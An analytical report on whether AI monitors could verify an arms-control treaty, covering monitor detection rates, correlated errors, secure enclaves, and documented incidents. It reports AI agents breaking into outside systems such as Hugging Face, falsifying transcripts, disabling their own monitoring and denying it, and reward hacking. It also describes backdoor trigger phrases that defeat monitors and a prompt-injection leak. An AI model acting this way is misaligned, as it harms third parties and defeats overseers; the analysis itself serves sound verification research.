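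Astra's results also show that a monitor's performance depends on the model it reads. A treaty commission could approve a monitor after excellent results with one model, then find that the same monitor performed poorly on the next. The commission would have to repeat the tests for every new model and decide what result to require. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says that it is still unclear how much monitorability is enough. For a treaty, the answer would depend partly on what a government could gain by cheating and lose if caught, which determine the detection rate needed to deter it. The monitor would have to achieve that rate against a government that is trying to cheat.

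### How a hostile state differs from a test set

None of the attackers in these tests had a government's resources. They spent about 1,700 hours on Anthropic's final system, roughly one employee's working year. A hundred government employees could do the same amount of work in little more than two days. The previous system, which had two classifiers and no probe, also got through the paid tests without a complete failure, but experts outside that program then broke it using substantial effort and automated tools.

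A detection rate of 95 percent is an average over a particular set of attempts. A state that discovers one reliable way past the monitor can use it every time, and the detection rate for its violations may be close to zero. Sharma and colleagues had a similar concern, so they paid people to find single methods that worked on many questions. A verifier can learn more from their results than from an average. But the results show only that the participants failed in the time they spent, and a state could keep trying for years.

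OpenAI's system card explains how the company chose the cases for testing its misuse monitors. Some are borderline or risky conversations from real traffic, some came from the company's investigators, and others are invented examples of behavior that OpenAI hadn't yet seen. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked them. The company chose difficult cases, which should make the measured detection rate lower than the rate for clumsy violations. But the set can contain only what OpenAI has noticed or imagined, so it leaves out any violation that got past everyone.

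Outside testers can look for weaknesses that the developer has missed. OpenAI says it gave government testers at the AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and its internal rules on misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the company's monitors and switch off some of the protections. This access helped them find weaknesses faster. A Chinese tester would need similar access to test an American monitor equally well, and would learn how to get past it.

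The monitor would also have to work under worse conditions than it does inside an AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic monitor models that they have trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas a government could build one that refused nothing. Both companies also have full access to their models' internal workings. OpenAI trains a separate version of its probe-like classifiers for each model because the internal patterns differ. A verifier could train such classifiers only if its rival gave it access to the model's internals, which may be among the rival's most valuable secrets. Without that access, the verifier would lose the component that let Anthropic's system use so little compute.

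False alarms are easier to measure than misses because reviewers can run the monitor on real traffic and read only what it flags. If it checked 3 million exchanges and raised no false alarms, they could be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate for that kind of traffic was below one in a million. To count misses, they would have to find the violations among everything the monitor had not flagged, so testers plant violations instead.

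### What a second monitor adds

The two governments could each supply a monitor and have both read the same traffic. If each misses 10 percent of violations and their misses are independent, only 1 percent will get past both. But the same disguise might fool them both. If each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two monitors each miss 10 percent of misuse and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 percent of misuse gets past both. The second monitor then catches 45 percent of what the first one misses, compared with 90 percent if their misses were independent.

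A second monitor can also reduce false alarms if an alarm counts only when both monitors raise it. The formula is the same, with the false alarm rate in place of *m*. The last column below uses the example's false alarm rate, at which each monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms a day.

| Correlation | Violations that both miss, if each misses 10% | False alarms a day that both raise |
|---|---|---|
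| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 5,000 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | about 8,000 |

Two monitors with independent false alarms would reach the target false-alarm rate of one in a million. If their false alarms had a correlation of only 0.1, the rate would be 100 times too high. Some correlation seems inevitable, since a harmless question about a dangerous virus is likely to look suspicious to any monitor.

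The governments would also have to choose which kind of error to reduce. If they count an alarm from either monitor, they miss fewer violations but may get up to twice as many false alarms. If they require both monitors to agree, they get fewer false alarms but could miss up to 19 percent of violations instead of 10.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar the mistakes of different models are. Accurate models often agree simply because they are both right, so its measure excludes the agreement expected by chance. Two monitors that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of cases if their mistakes were independent. If they actually agree on 91 percent, halfway from 82 to 100, the score is 0.5, and they are both wrong 5.5 percent of the time, as in the calculation above. The full measure also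 accounts for how confident each model is and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

They applied it to 130 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that errors overlap more when two models share a developer or a basic design. If misuse monitors follow this pattern, each new generation will detect more misuse, but adding a second monitor will help less.

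Goel and colleagues also tested models as judges. Nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for each model's accuracy. For example, a large version of Qwen, a Chinese model, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama, an American model. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had scored 51 percent and the smaller Qwen 41 percent. The judge may have favored its own model family rather than Chinese models in general, and marking exam answers is different from detecting misuse. Still, a verifier might reasonably prefer a monitor that isn't closely related to the AI it monitors.

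The same researchers also studied training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model gained more when the two made different mistakes. On average, its accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, which was higher than the weaker model's accuracy. This gives some support to Shulman's cross-examination plan, since the weaker AI may know something that the stronger one lacks if the two aren't too alike.

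*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, found even more overlap. It compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three American companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

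These figures may exaggerate how much a second monitor would overlap with the first. Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no particular blind spot. For example, two cautious forecasters who put every event at 50 percent will make identical errors, which are perfectly correlated. Finding a violation in a text is a different task from forecasting, so monitors' errors could be more or less correlated than these figures suggest.

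Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe and two separate misuse classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract forbidden information. The two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the better classifier's. Combining the probe with the better classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, although the researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the same data on which they tested it. All three had learned from much the same examples, but the probe read the guarded model's internal numbers while the classifiers read the text. Giving two monitors different information may therefore reduce their shared mistakes more than buying them from different companies would. OpenAI also tries to prevent shared errors among its safeguards by keeping Astra's training to refuse biological misuse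 separate from the training of the classifiers that monitor it.

For the United States and China, the relevant comparison is between an American and a Chinese monitor. The two may well differ somewhat, since they would probably learn from different examples and work best in different languages. They may well also overlap, because both would learn from much of the same public text and developers sometimes train their models on each other's outputs. The forecasting study doesn't settle this because all three of its models were American. Goel and colleagues included models from both countries, but they sorted them by developer and accuracy rather than by country, and the questions had nothing to do with misuse.

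The two governments could estimate how strongly their monitors' misses are correlated by running both monitors on the same staged violations. A few hundred cases would give a rough estimate, if each monitor missed enough of them. But the comparison would also show each government which violations the other's monitor missed, and those that both missed would be the most useful to a government that wanted to cheat.

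## What AI monitoring has caught and missed in practice

Nobody knows how many violations the monitors miss in live systems, because nobody plants test violations there. But AI companies have published a good deal about the violations they discovered in 2025 and 2026, often with enough dates to work out who noticed first and how long it took.

### Spies and criminals

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its model Claude. Its investigators concluded that a group backed by the Chinese government was using the model to break into other organisations' computers. They named the group GTG-1002, after "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for people who abuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the case public on November 13. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared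 its findings with government agencies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic also added new classifiers and began developing tools for earlier detection.

This comes as close as any public case to a monitor catching a rival state. But Anthropic could see the attackers' requests and cut them off because it was running the model. If the same group had used a Chinese model in a Chinese data center, Anthropic would have seen nothing. An arms control monitor would have to work under those conditions.

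A developer usually needs several steps to find such users. Classifiers first pick out suspicious exchanges. Investigators then check what else the account has done, since requests that seem harmless individually may form a pattern. They also search for other accounts with the same tools, servers or targets, and compare their findings with reports from security companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user whose methods and targets fitted Russian espionage and matched public reports about a known group. It also describes a French-speaking criminal who had exposed the address of one of his own servers. AI may do the first reading, but much of the later work depends on people, outside evidence and the attackers' mistakes.

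Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in the report, though often after the damage was done. The Russian group had already taken email from at least eight organisations. Some criminals used a stolen key to access AI through another company's account for about three weeks. They would have looked like a legitimate customer to a monitor that relied on account history. In another case, an attacker went from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Reviewing that day's alarms the next morning would have been too late to protect this victim, though it might have helped protect later ones.

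These successes don't show the detection rate, which also depends on how many violations the company missed. Thirty published cases could be 91 percent of 33 violations or 1 percent of 3,000. An increase in cases from one report to the next could mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic also chose cases that were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". It found almost no misuse of its most powerful models, which might mean that their safeguards work, that few criminals have access to them, or that the people misusing them are better at hiding. OpenAI's similar collections of cases have the same problem.

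### The attack on Hugging Face

Nobody directed the best-documented violation of 2026. In July, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to break into software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and had meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

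OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, according to the technical report it published on August 26. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and noticed the message board, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal server, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

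The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but it didn't know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

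An alert on July 19 finally led OpenAI to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, although the alert was about their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the test five and a half hours later. By then, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and said that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made the discovery nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began, with help from Hugging Face's evidence.

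Gallagher, Manson and Robertson also report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Hugging Face, an American company, investigated the attack by American AI using a model from the Chinese company Z.ai because it couldn't rely on an American one. Z.ai had released the model for anyone to run, so Hugging Face didn't have to send its records to China.

### Would a better monitor have stopped it?

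OpenAI already had an AI monitor that could read agents' reasoning. By March 2026, a version of GPT-5.4 was checking the company's internal coding agents and had reviewed tens of millions of interactions, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. But OpenAI had focused this monitoring on coding rather than on research tests such as ExploitGym. The alarms in June and July came from tools that monitor networks, accounts and servers.

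OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the scorer. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what to look for, and a fair test would also measure how often the monitor raises false alarms. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so it can't confirm the claim or most of the dates above.

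An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Suppose a monitor covers a share *c* of the relevant work and flags a share *d* of the violations in that work, and people act in time on a share *r* of the true alarms. The share of all violations that get a timely response is then *cdr*. With *c* at 90 percent, *d* at 95 percent and *r* at 80 percent, this is only 68 percent. Raising *d* to 100 percent would increase it to 72 percent, still well short of the 90 percent needed to deter a government that could gain nine times what it risked. In OpenAI's case, the AI monitor covered almost none of the test, and staff who received warnings let the test continue or restarted it.

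OpenAI has since tried to improve coverage and response. It aims to have monitors read the reasoning and actions of every model connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered.

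Pausing a test before there is proof of a problem is sensible for a company that can restart it the next day. Under a treaty, the operator would lose time whenever the monitor was wrong, and a rival might learn how to trigger alarms on purpose. But requiring proof before stopping would repeat the mistake of June 27, when staff let the activity continue because it came from a security test, an explanation that was true and sounded innocent.

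OpenAI now also monitors some agents for its customers. The service's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that the monitor can stop a conversation, but that a flag means only that someone should review what the agent did.

Reading the records afterwards was difficult too. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. The three investigators also found that the agents under investigation had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts to make one action look like another, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors read.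 The two statements may refer to different records, but a treaty monitor would need logs that the monitored agent can't edit.

### What the companies found when they looked back

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked its own tests. Its AI agents searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity sessions and found that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic announced the findings on July 30. It had meant to keep the models offline, but an error had connected them to the internet. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher and colleagues that "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them."

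That is about one known incident for every 47,000 sessions. But the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the AI never reviewed them. They included a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

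The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reported that Anthropic's investigation also found Claude had sometimes discounted evidence that it was on the real internet. If a model wrongly concludes that it is in an exercise, its reasoning may look like that of a model doing permitted work, which could mislead a monitor that relies on that reasoning. The monitor would need separate evidence of what the model was connected to. Anthropic later agreed to give METR broad access to transcripts and employees.

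From mid-May, OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read websites also left messages for one another on a German-language wiki, where they reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers published the evidence in early September. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI had known for weeks and had decided not to disclose the incident because it resembled others the company had already shared. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reported that independent investigators then found at least ten more sites the agents had used between May and July, including a chemistry wiki and the personal websites of two Polish tech workers. The investigators didn't need access to OpenAI's logs because the agents had left their messages in public.

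Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI agents had entered the national health data portal without permission in June, reportedly on the 18th, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı*. OpenAI reportedly learned of the entry in August and told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. The company also confirmed unauthorised access to sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commerce Department.

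OpenAI's public list later grew to 19 incidents. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* describes four from June, three of which the company discovered only in August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it. In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government site that had refused its request. A second AI marked some of that agent's answers right and some wrong, but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised access.

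A miss of this kind can cause more violations if it happens during training. Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that a grader that doesn't notice cheating rewards it, which makes it more likely next time. OpenAI's technical report supports him. In one training run behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack, agents received rewards for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended, and they did so more often as training went on. Detection rates usually don't account for this effect of misses on later violations.

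| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 uses Claude for espionage | Under way by mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic |
| Claude's fourth known break-in | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR |
| Claude's other three break-ins | From April 2026 | Late July 2026 | Anthropic's AI search of old tests |
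| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | From mid-May 2026 | Some weeks before September 2026 | Unclear; outsiders made it public |
| OpenAI agents enter an Australian health portal | June 18, 2026 (reported) | August 2026 (reported) | OpenAI, apparently |
| OpenAI agent spends from a stranger's wallet | June 26, 2026 | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | Hugging Face |
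| OpenAI agent gets around internet limits in training | September 20, 2026 | By September 25, 2026 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | October 3 and 6, 2026 | October 6, 2026, for the second | OpenAI |

The Press Trust of India reported the September 20 case, in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot and OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI then said it would pause other work in which its most capable models used tools.

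The detection delays in the table shrink from months in the spring to days in the autumn. Some of this improvement may be real, since OpenAI expanded its monitoring in between. But a September violation that takes six months to discover can't appear in the table yet, so the latest cases listed will always be ones that were caught quickly. The table also includes only a small selection of incidents. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (*OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity*, Slashdot, 2026).

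### Agents that weakened their own monitors

The two October cases happened during routine programming at OpenAI. On October 3, an agent repairing a program turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the case OpenAI discovered on October 6, an agent moving a program to a new system removed its connection to a monitor to match an example it was copying, then told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it didn't yet have a "satisfying explanation".

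Each agent misread an ordinary instruction and could edit the code that connected the monitor, so neither needed a plan to escape oversight. A treaty monitor would be safer on separate equipment that the monitored AI couldn't change, such as the proposed device on the cables leaving a data center. The operator's staff would still have physical access to that equipment, so the verifier would also need seals or inspectors.

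In the first case, the monitor kept recording and saving reports while the alerts were off, according to Denar.mk's *AI агентите ја презедоа контролата*. To the security team, this would have looked the same as a day without incidents. A verifier could guard against that by planting harmless test violations at random times and checking that the alarms arrived. If one test in four produced no alarm, the verifier would know something was wrong without reading any of the operator's traffic. OpenAI is adding automatic tests of its own controls for a similar reason.

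The AI doing the checking can itself misbehave. Financiarul also reports that on October 6, a model OpenAI had assigned to automatic checking tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

### Undetected cases and dishonest operators

Comparing the results of two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed, a method biologists also use to count animals. Suppose a company's search finds 40 incidents and outside investigators find 20, with 8 on both lists. The outsiders found a fifth of the company's 40, which suggests that they find about a fifth of all incidents. Their 20 would then imply a total of about 100, including about 48 that neither search found. OpenAI and the outside investigators could compare their lists of websites in this way. But if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous cases, the overlap will be inflated and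 the estimated total will be too low. The outsiders also cannot find incidents that left no trace outside the company.

None of the companies in these cases was trying to carry out the violation. OpenAI was slow to disclose some incidents, but it kept the logs, searched them and compared its findings with Hugging Face's evidence. A government with a secret program could run it on computers that the monitor didn't cover. If an alarm still went off, the government could attribute it to a security test. OpenAI's staff found that explanation on June 27, and it was true. A verifier would have trouble telling a true explanation from a false one without reading the test's records, which might contain the operator's best methods of attack.

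Hugging Face could recognise the attack because it was the target, and its records pointed to OpenAI. A state that used AI to attack a rival's computers would run a similar risk of being detected and identified, although it could route the attack through other people's machines to hide its role. A secret training run or a request for help with a pathogen has no victim to notice it until somebody uses the result.

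## Whether rival states could trust the same monitor

To catch a secret training run or a request about a pathogen before it does harm, a monitor has to read material that a government wants to keep from its rival. Suppose an AI monitor reads the records of a Chinese data center on behalf of the United States. The American government can't trust the monitor's answer if China might have altered the monitor or trained it to overlook certain projects. The Chinese government needs to believe that the monitor reveals only the answer. Good test results won't satisfy either government, because a monitor can pass every test and still have a blind spot or a leak that its maker put there on purpose.

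### Information barriers for warheads

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when they wanted to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. A detector outside the container can measure the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium gives off, but the full measurements would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed an *information barrier*, a device that measures secret material and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

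The device had detectors and a computer behind shielding. The computer checked whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. It then showed the inspectors a green lamp if the container passed and a red one if it didn't, without revealing the measurements.

Deciding who should supply the equipment was harder. The host country, which owned the warheads, feared that a device from the inspectors might store or transmit the measurements. The inspectors feared that a device from the host would show a green light for any object. They couldn't resolve this by examining the device afterwards, because it might contain secrets once it had measured a warhead, and the host wouldn't let it leave. Each side therefore distrusted any equipment that the other had handled alone.

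In 2007 Britain and Norway began the UK-Norway Initiative, in which they jointly designed an information barrier from simple parts that both could inspect. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the country with the warheads and Britain played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt standing in for plutonium. Neither this project nor the Trilateral Initiative led to a treaty that used an information barrier.

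Random selection can reduce the distrust. Suppose the host supplies ten copies of the device, and the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and five others to take apart. If the host has tampered with one copy, the inspectors have only a one in ten chance of measuring with it. Tampering with more copies makes the cheating less likely to succeed, because the inspectors will probably take one of them apart. But this assumes that an engineer who opens the device can recognise a rogue circuit, and nobody can reliably recognise tampering in the billions of numbers inside an AI model.

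An AI monitor's job is also harder than comparing a few measurements with fixed limits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones, so the monitor would have to understand what it read.

### An information barrier for text

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, proposed using an AI model as a trusted third party between people who want to keep secrets from each other. They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment. One of their examples is a regulator that wants to know whether a company protects its customers' data, while the company wants to keep its code private. For an agreement between the United States and China, it might work like this:

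1. The two governments agree on a model, the question it will answer, the kind of record it will read and the answers it may give. The question might be "Does this record contain a plan to attack a power grid?", with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers.
2. The operator loads the model into a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that can prove which program it ran without revealing the data. Both governments check the proof.
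3. The operator sends encrypted records to the enclave, which decrypts them and compares them with hashes that the verifier collected earlier.
4. The model reads the records, and a separate program blocks any output except the permitted answers.
5. Both governments receive the answer, and the enclave erases everything else.

An agreement would need hash comparisons, which Shumailov and colleagues' proposal doesn't include, to stop the operator from substituting innocent records. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. An information barrier can confirm that a container holds plutonium, but not that the plutonium came from the warhead the host claims to have dismantled.

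The enclave proves what software it is running through an attestation, which *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software before running it. The chip signs a report of these hashes, along with a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The user compares the hashes with those of the expected software. If the software is public, the user can build a copy from the source code and calculate the hashes independently. The user sends data only if everything matches.

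Deleting the records matters as much as keeping them sealed. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes two generals who tour each other's bases, negotiate the result of a war without fighting it, and then take a pill that makes them forget what they saw. Without the pill, neither would show the other a secret weapon. An enclave that provably deletes its data could make an AI forget in the same way.

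Cryptographers can already calculate some answers from secret data without an AI. In the standard example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing how much money they have. But these methods require an exactly defined question, and nobody knows how to turn a vague one like "Is this a plan of attack?" into a formula. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a capable model could answer such questions. Users would then have a weaker guarantee, because they would be relying on the model's judgment instead of a mathematical proof.

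The researchers' own test shows why AI should be used only where it is needed. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks in which every point had one of three colors, and asked it to check that no two connected points had the same color. It was right only 35 percent of the time and accepted just 14 percent of the correct colorings. Newer models should do much better, but a few lines of ordinary code would make no mistakes, and the researchers found that models were better at writing such code than at doing the check themselves. Under a treaty, ordinary programs could add up the computation in a training run, leaving the AI to judge what a text is for.

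Scher and Thiergart thought AI systems that work on secret data and release only a harmless result were one to four years away. They also pointed out that a model capable enough for a task might not be trustworthy enough for it.

### Three trials

In the first trial, in 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and code to test it. Anthropic could see the code but not the questions, and the institute couldn't see the model's internal numbers. The enclave issued certificates that it had run only code both sides had approved, and the test took less than two hours.

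The trial demonstrated the procedure, but it involved no secrets, so nobody had a reason to attack it. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. Trask and colleagues say the test used only five rows of that dataset.

*Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a system that tests a model in an enclave and publishes a signed record linking the model, the test and the result. Users can later check that the model answering them is the one that passed. The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an American model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves, using three tests of 500 prompts each. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 percent for the full version outside the enclave.

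The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves had no AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of an AI chip, since the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with suitable AI chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5 percent extra computing for the newer chips they used, but they did not measure it.

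Trask and colleagues reported the most realistic trial in November 2026. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose internal numbers it keeps secret. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which audits AI systems, used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The model and prompts went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the answers themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on the same model with its own private prompts. The paper doesn't report scores from either test.

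In principle, each side in this trial could hide parts of its code from the other. The enclave would allow the hidden parts to use only approved mathematical operations, none of which could send data out. But Google's code included proprietary operations that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI agreed to the test without being able to check everything. Google also provided the service that verified the attestation. AVERI may have had good reasons to trust Google, but China would not accept an American monitor on those terms.

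The three trials show that two organisations can bring secrets to the same machine and agree on what it will run, which is only part of what a treaty would need. The trials tested models, and the people involved wanted the tests to succeed. None used an AI monitor to search an operator's records for violations.

### Whose chips?

An enclave replaces some of the trust in a rival with trust in the company that made the chip. Trask and colleagues say the protection depends on that company not colluding with the computer's owner. The chips in all three trials came from American companies. Here too, each government would suspect the other's chips. China would worry that American chips might leak its records, and the United States would worry that Chinese chips might forge the attestation.

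The operator also has the machine in its building, where its engineers can attack it with tools that ordinary hackers don't have. Schlegel and Sun note that researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring, for example, the timing of memory use. According to Shumailov and colleagues, the H100 doesn't protect data in its own memory as well as an enclave on an ordinary processor does, so users need to isolate it physically and switch it off between jobs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the problems that need more research.

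Inspectors could destroy a random sample of chips to look for changes, as with the copies of the warhead detector. An auditing framework by Miles Brundage and colleagues includes this at its highest level, along with surprise inspections and monitoring designed to detect deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Brundage and his colleagues don't think that level is feasible yet.

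The two countries could also run the same job on chips from several manufacturers and compare the answers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the answer more reliable but the secrets less safe, because a single compromised enclave can leak them. Suppose each of three enclaves has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised, allowing a cheat to forge every answer, is only 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one can leak the secrets is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent.

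The extra risk of a leak would matter less if all three enclaves were in a sealed room that only the agreed answer could leave. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes roughly this approach. Both sides would need to trust only simple analog parts that they could inspect. For everything else, they would repeat the computations, compare the results and physically guard the equipment. The design resembles the device by Cankaya and colleagues that uses an optical splitter to keep the two sides' electronics apart.

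### Why a genuine attestation isn't enough

Even if the hardware works perfectly, an attestation confirms to the verifier only that the model in the enclave is the one both governments agreed on. That model could still have a blind spot that makes it miss a violation, and this would not affect the attestation.

The maker of a monitor could plant a hidden exception in it. For example, the monitor might flag every plan to attack a power grid unless the text contained a particular phrase, which the operator would then add to its real plans. If the phrase consisted of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10⁴⁰ possibilities, far too many to test. Testers could plant thousands of violations in the records and see the monitor flag them all without finding the phrase. Inspecting the model's weights may not help either. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that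 the maker of some kinds of model can plant behavior that no practical inspection of the finished model will find.

Rewording each record before the monitor reads it might remove the phrase, but both governments would have to trust the rewording program. The governments could also retrain the monitor on the same data, as Rob Wiblin suggested to Carl Shulman. If the result were identical, they would know that the maker had followed the published training procedure. They would still have to check the data for examples that taught the monitor to ignore the phrase.

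The operator might be able to fool the monitor without a planted blind spot, by putting an instruction in its records to treat an attack plan as an approved exercise. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar trick on an AI agent running in an enclave. A user told the agent a secret, asked it not to share it, and then asked for a cafe's opening hours. The cafe's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address without mentioning it. The agent sent the secret and gave the user only the opening hours. The enclave worked as designed, but it wasn't designed to detect whether the agent was being fooled.

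### How much a yes or no reveals

A monitor that could write freely would be bad at keeping secrets, even if it did not intend to reveal them. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave several models a secret word and told them not to reveal it while they wrote a story. When the secret was "lighthouse", one model wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A guesser shown a story and two possible secrets would be right half the time by chance. The actual rates were 70.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79.3 percent for Llama 4.

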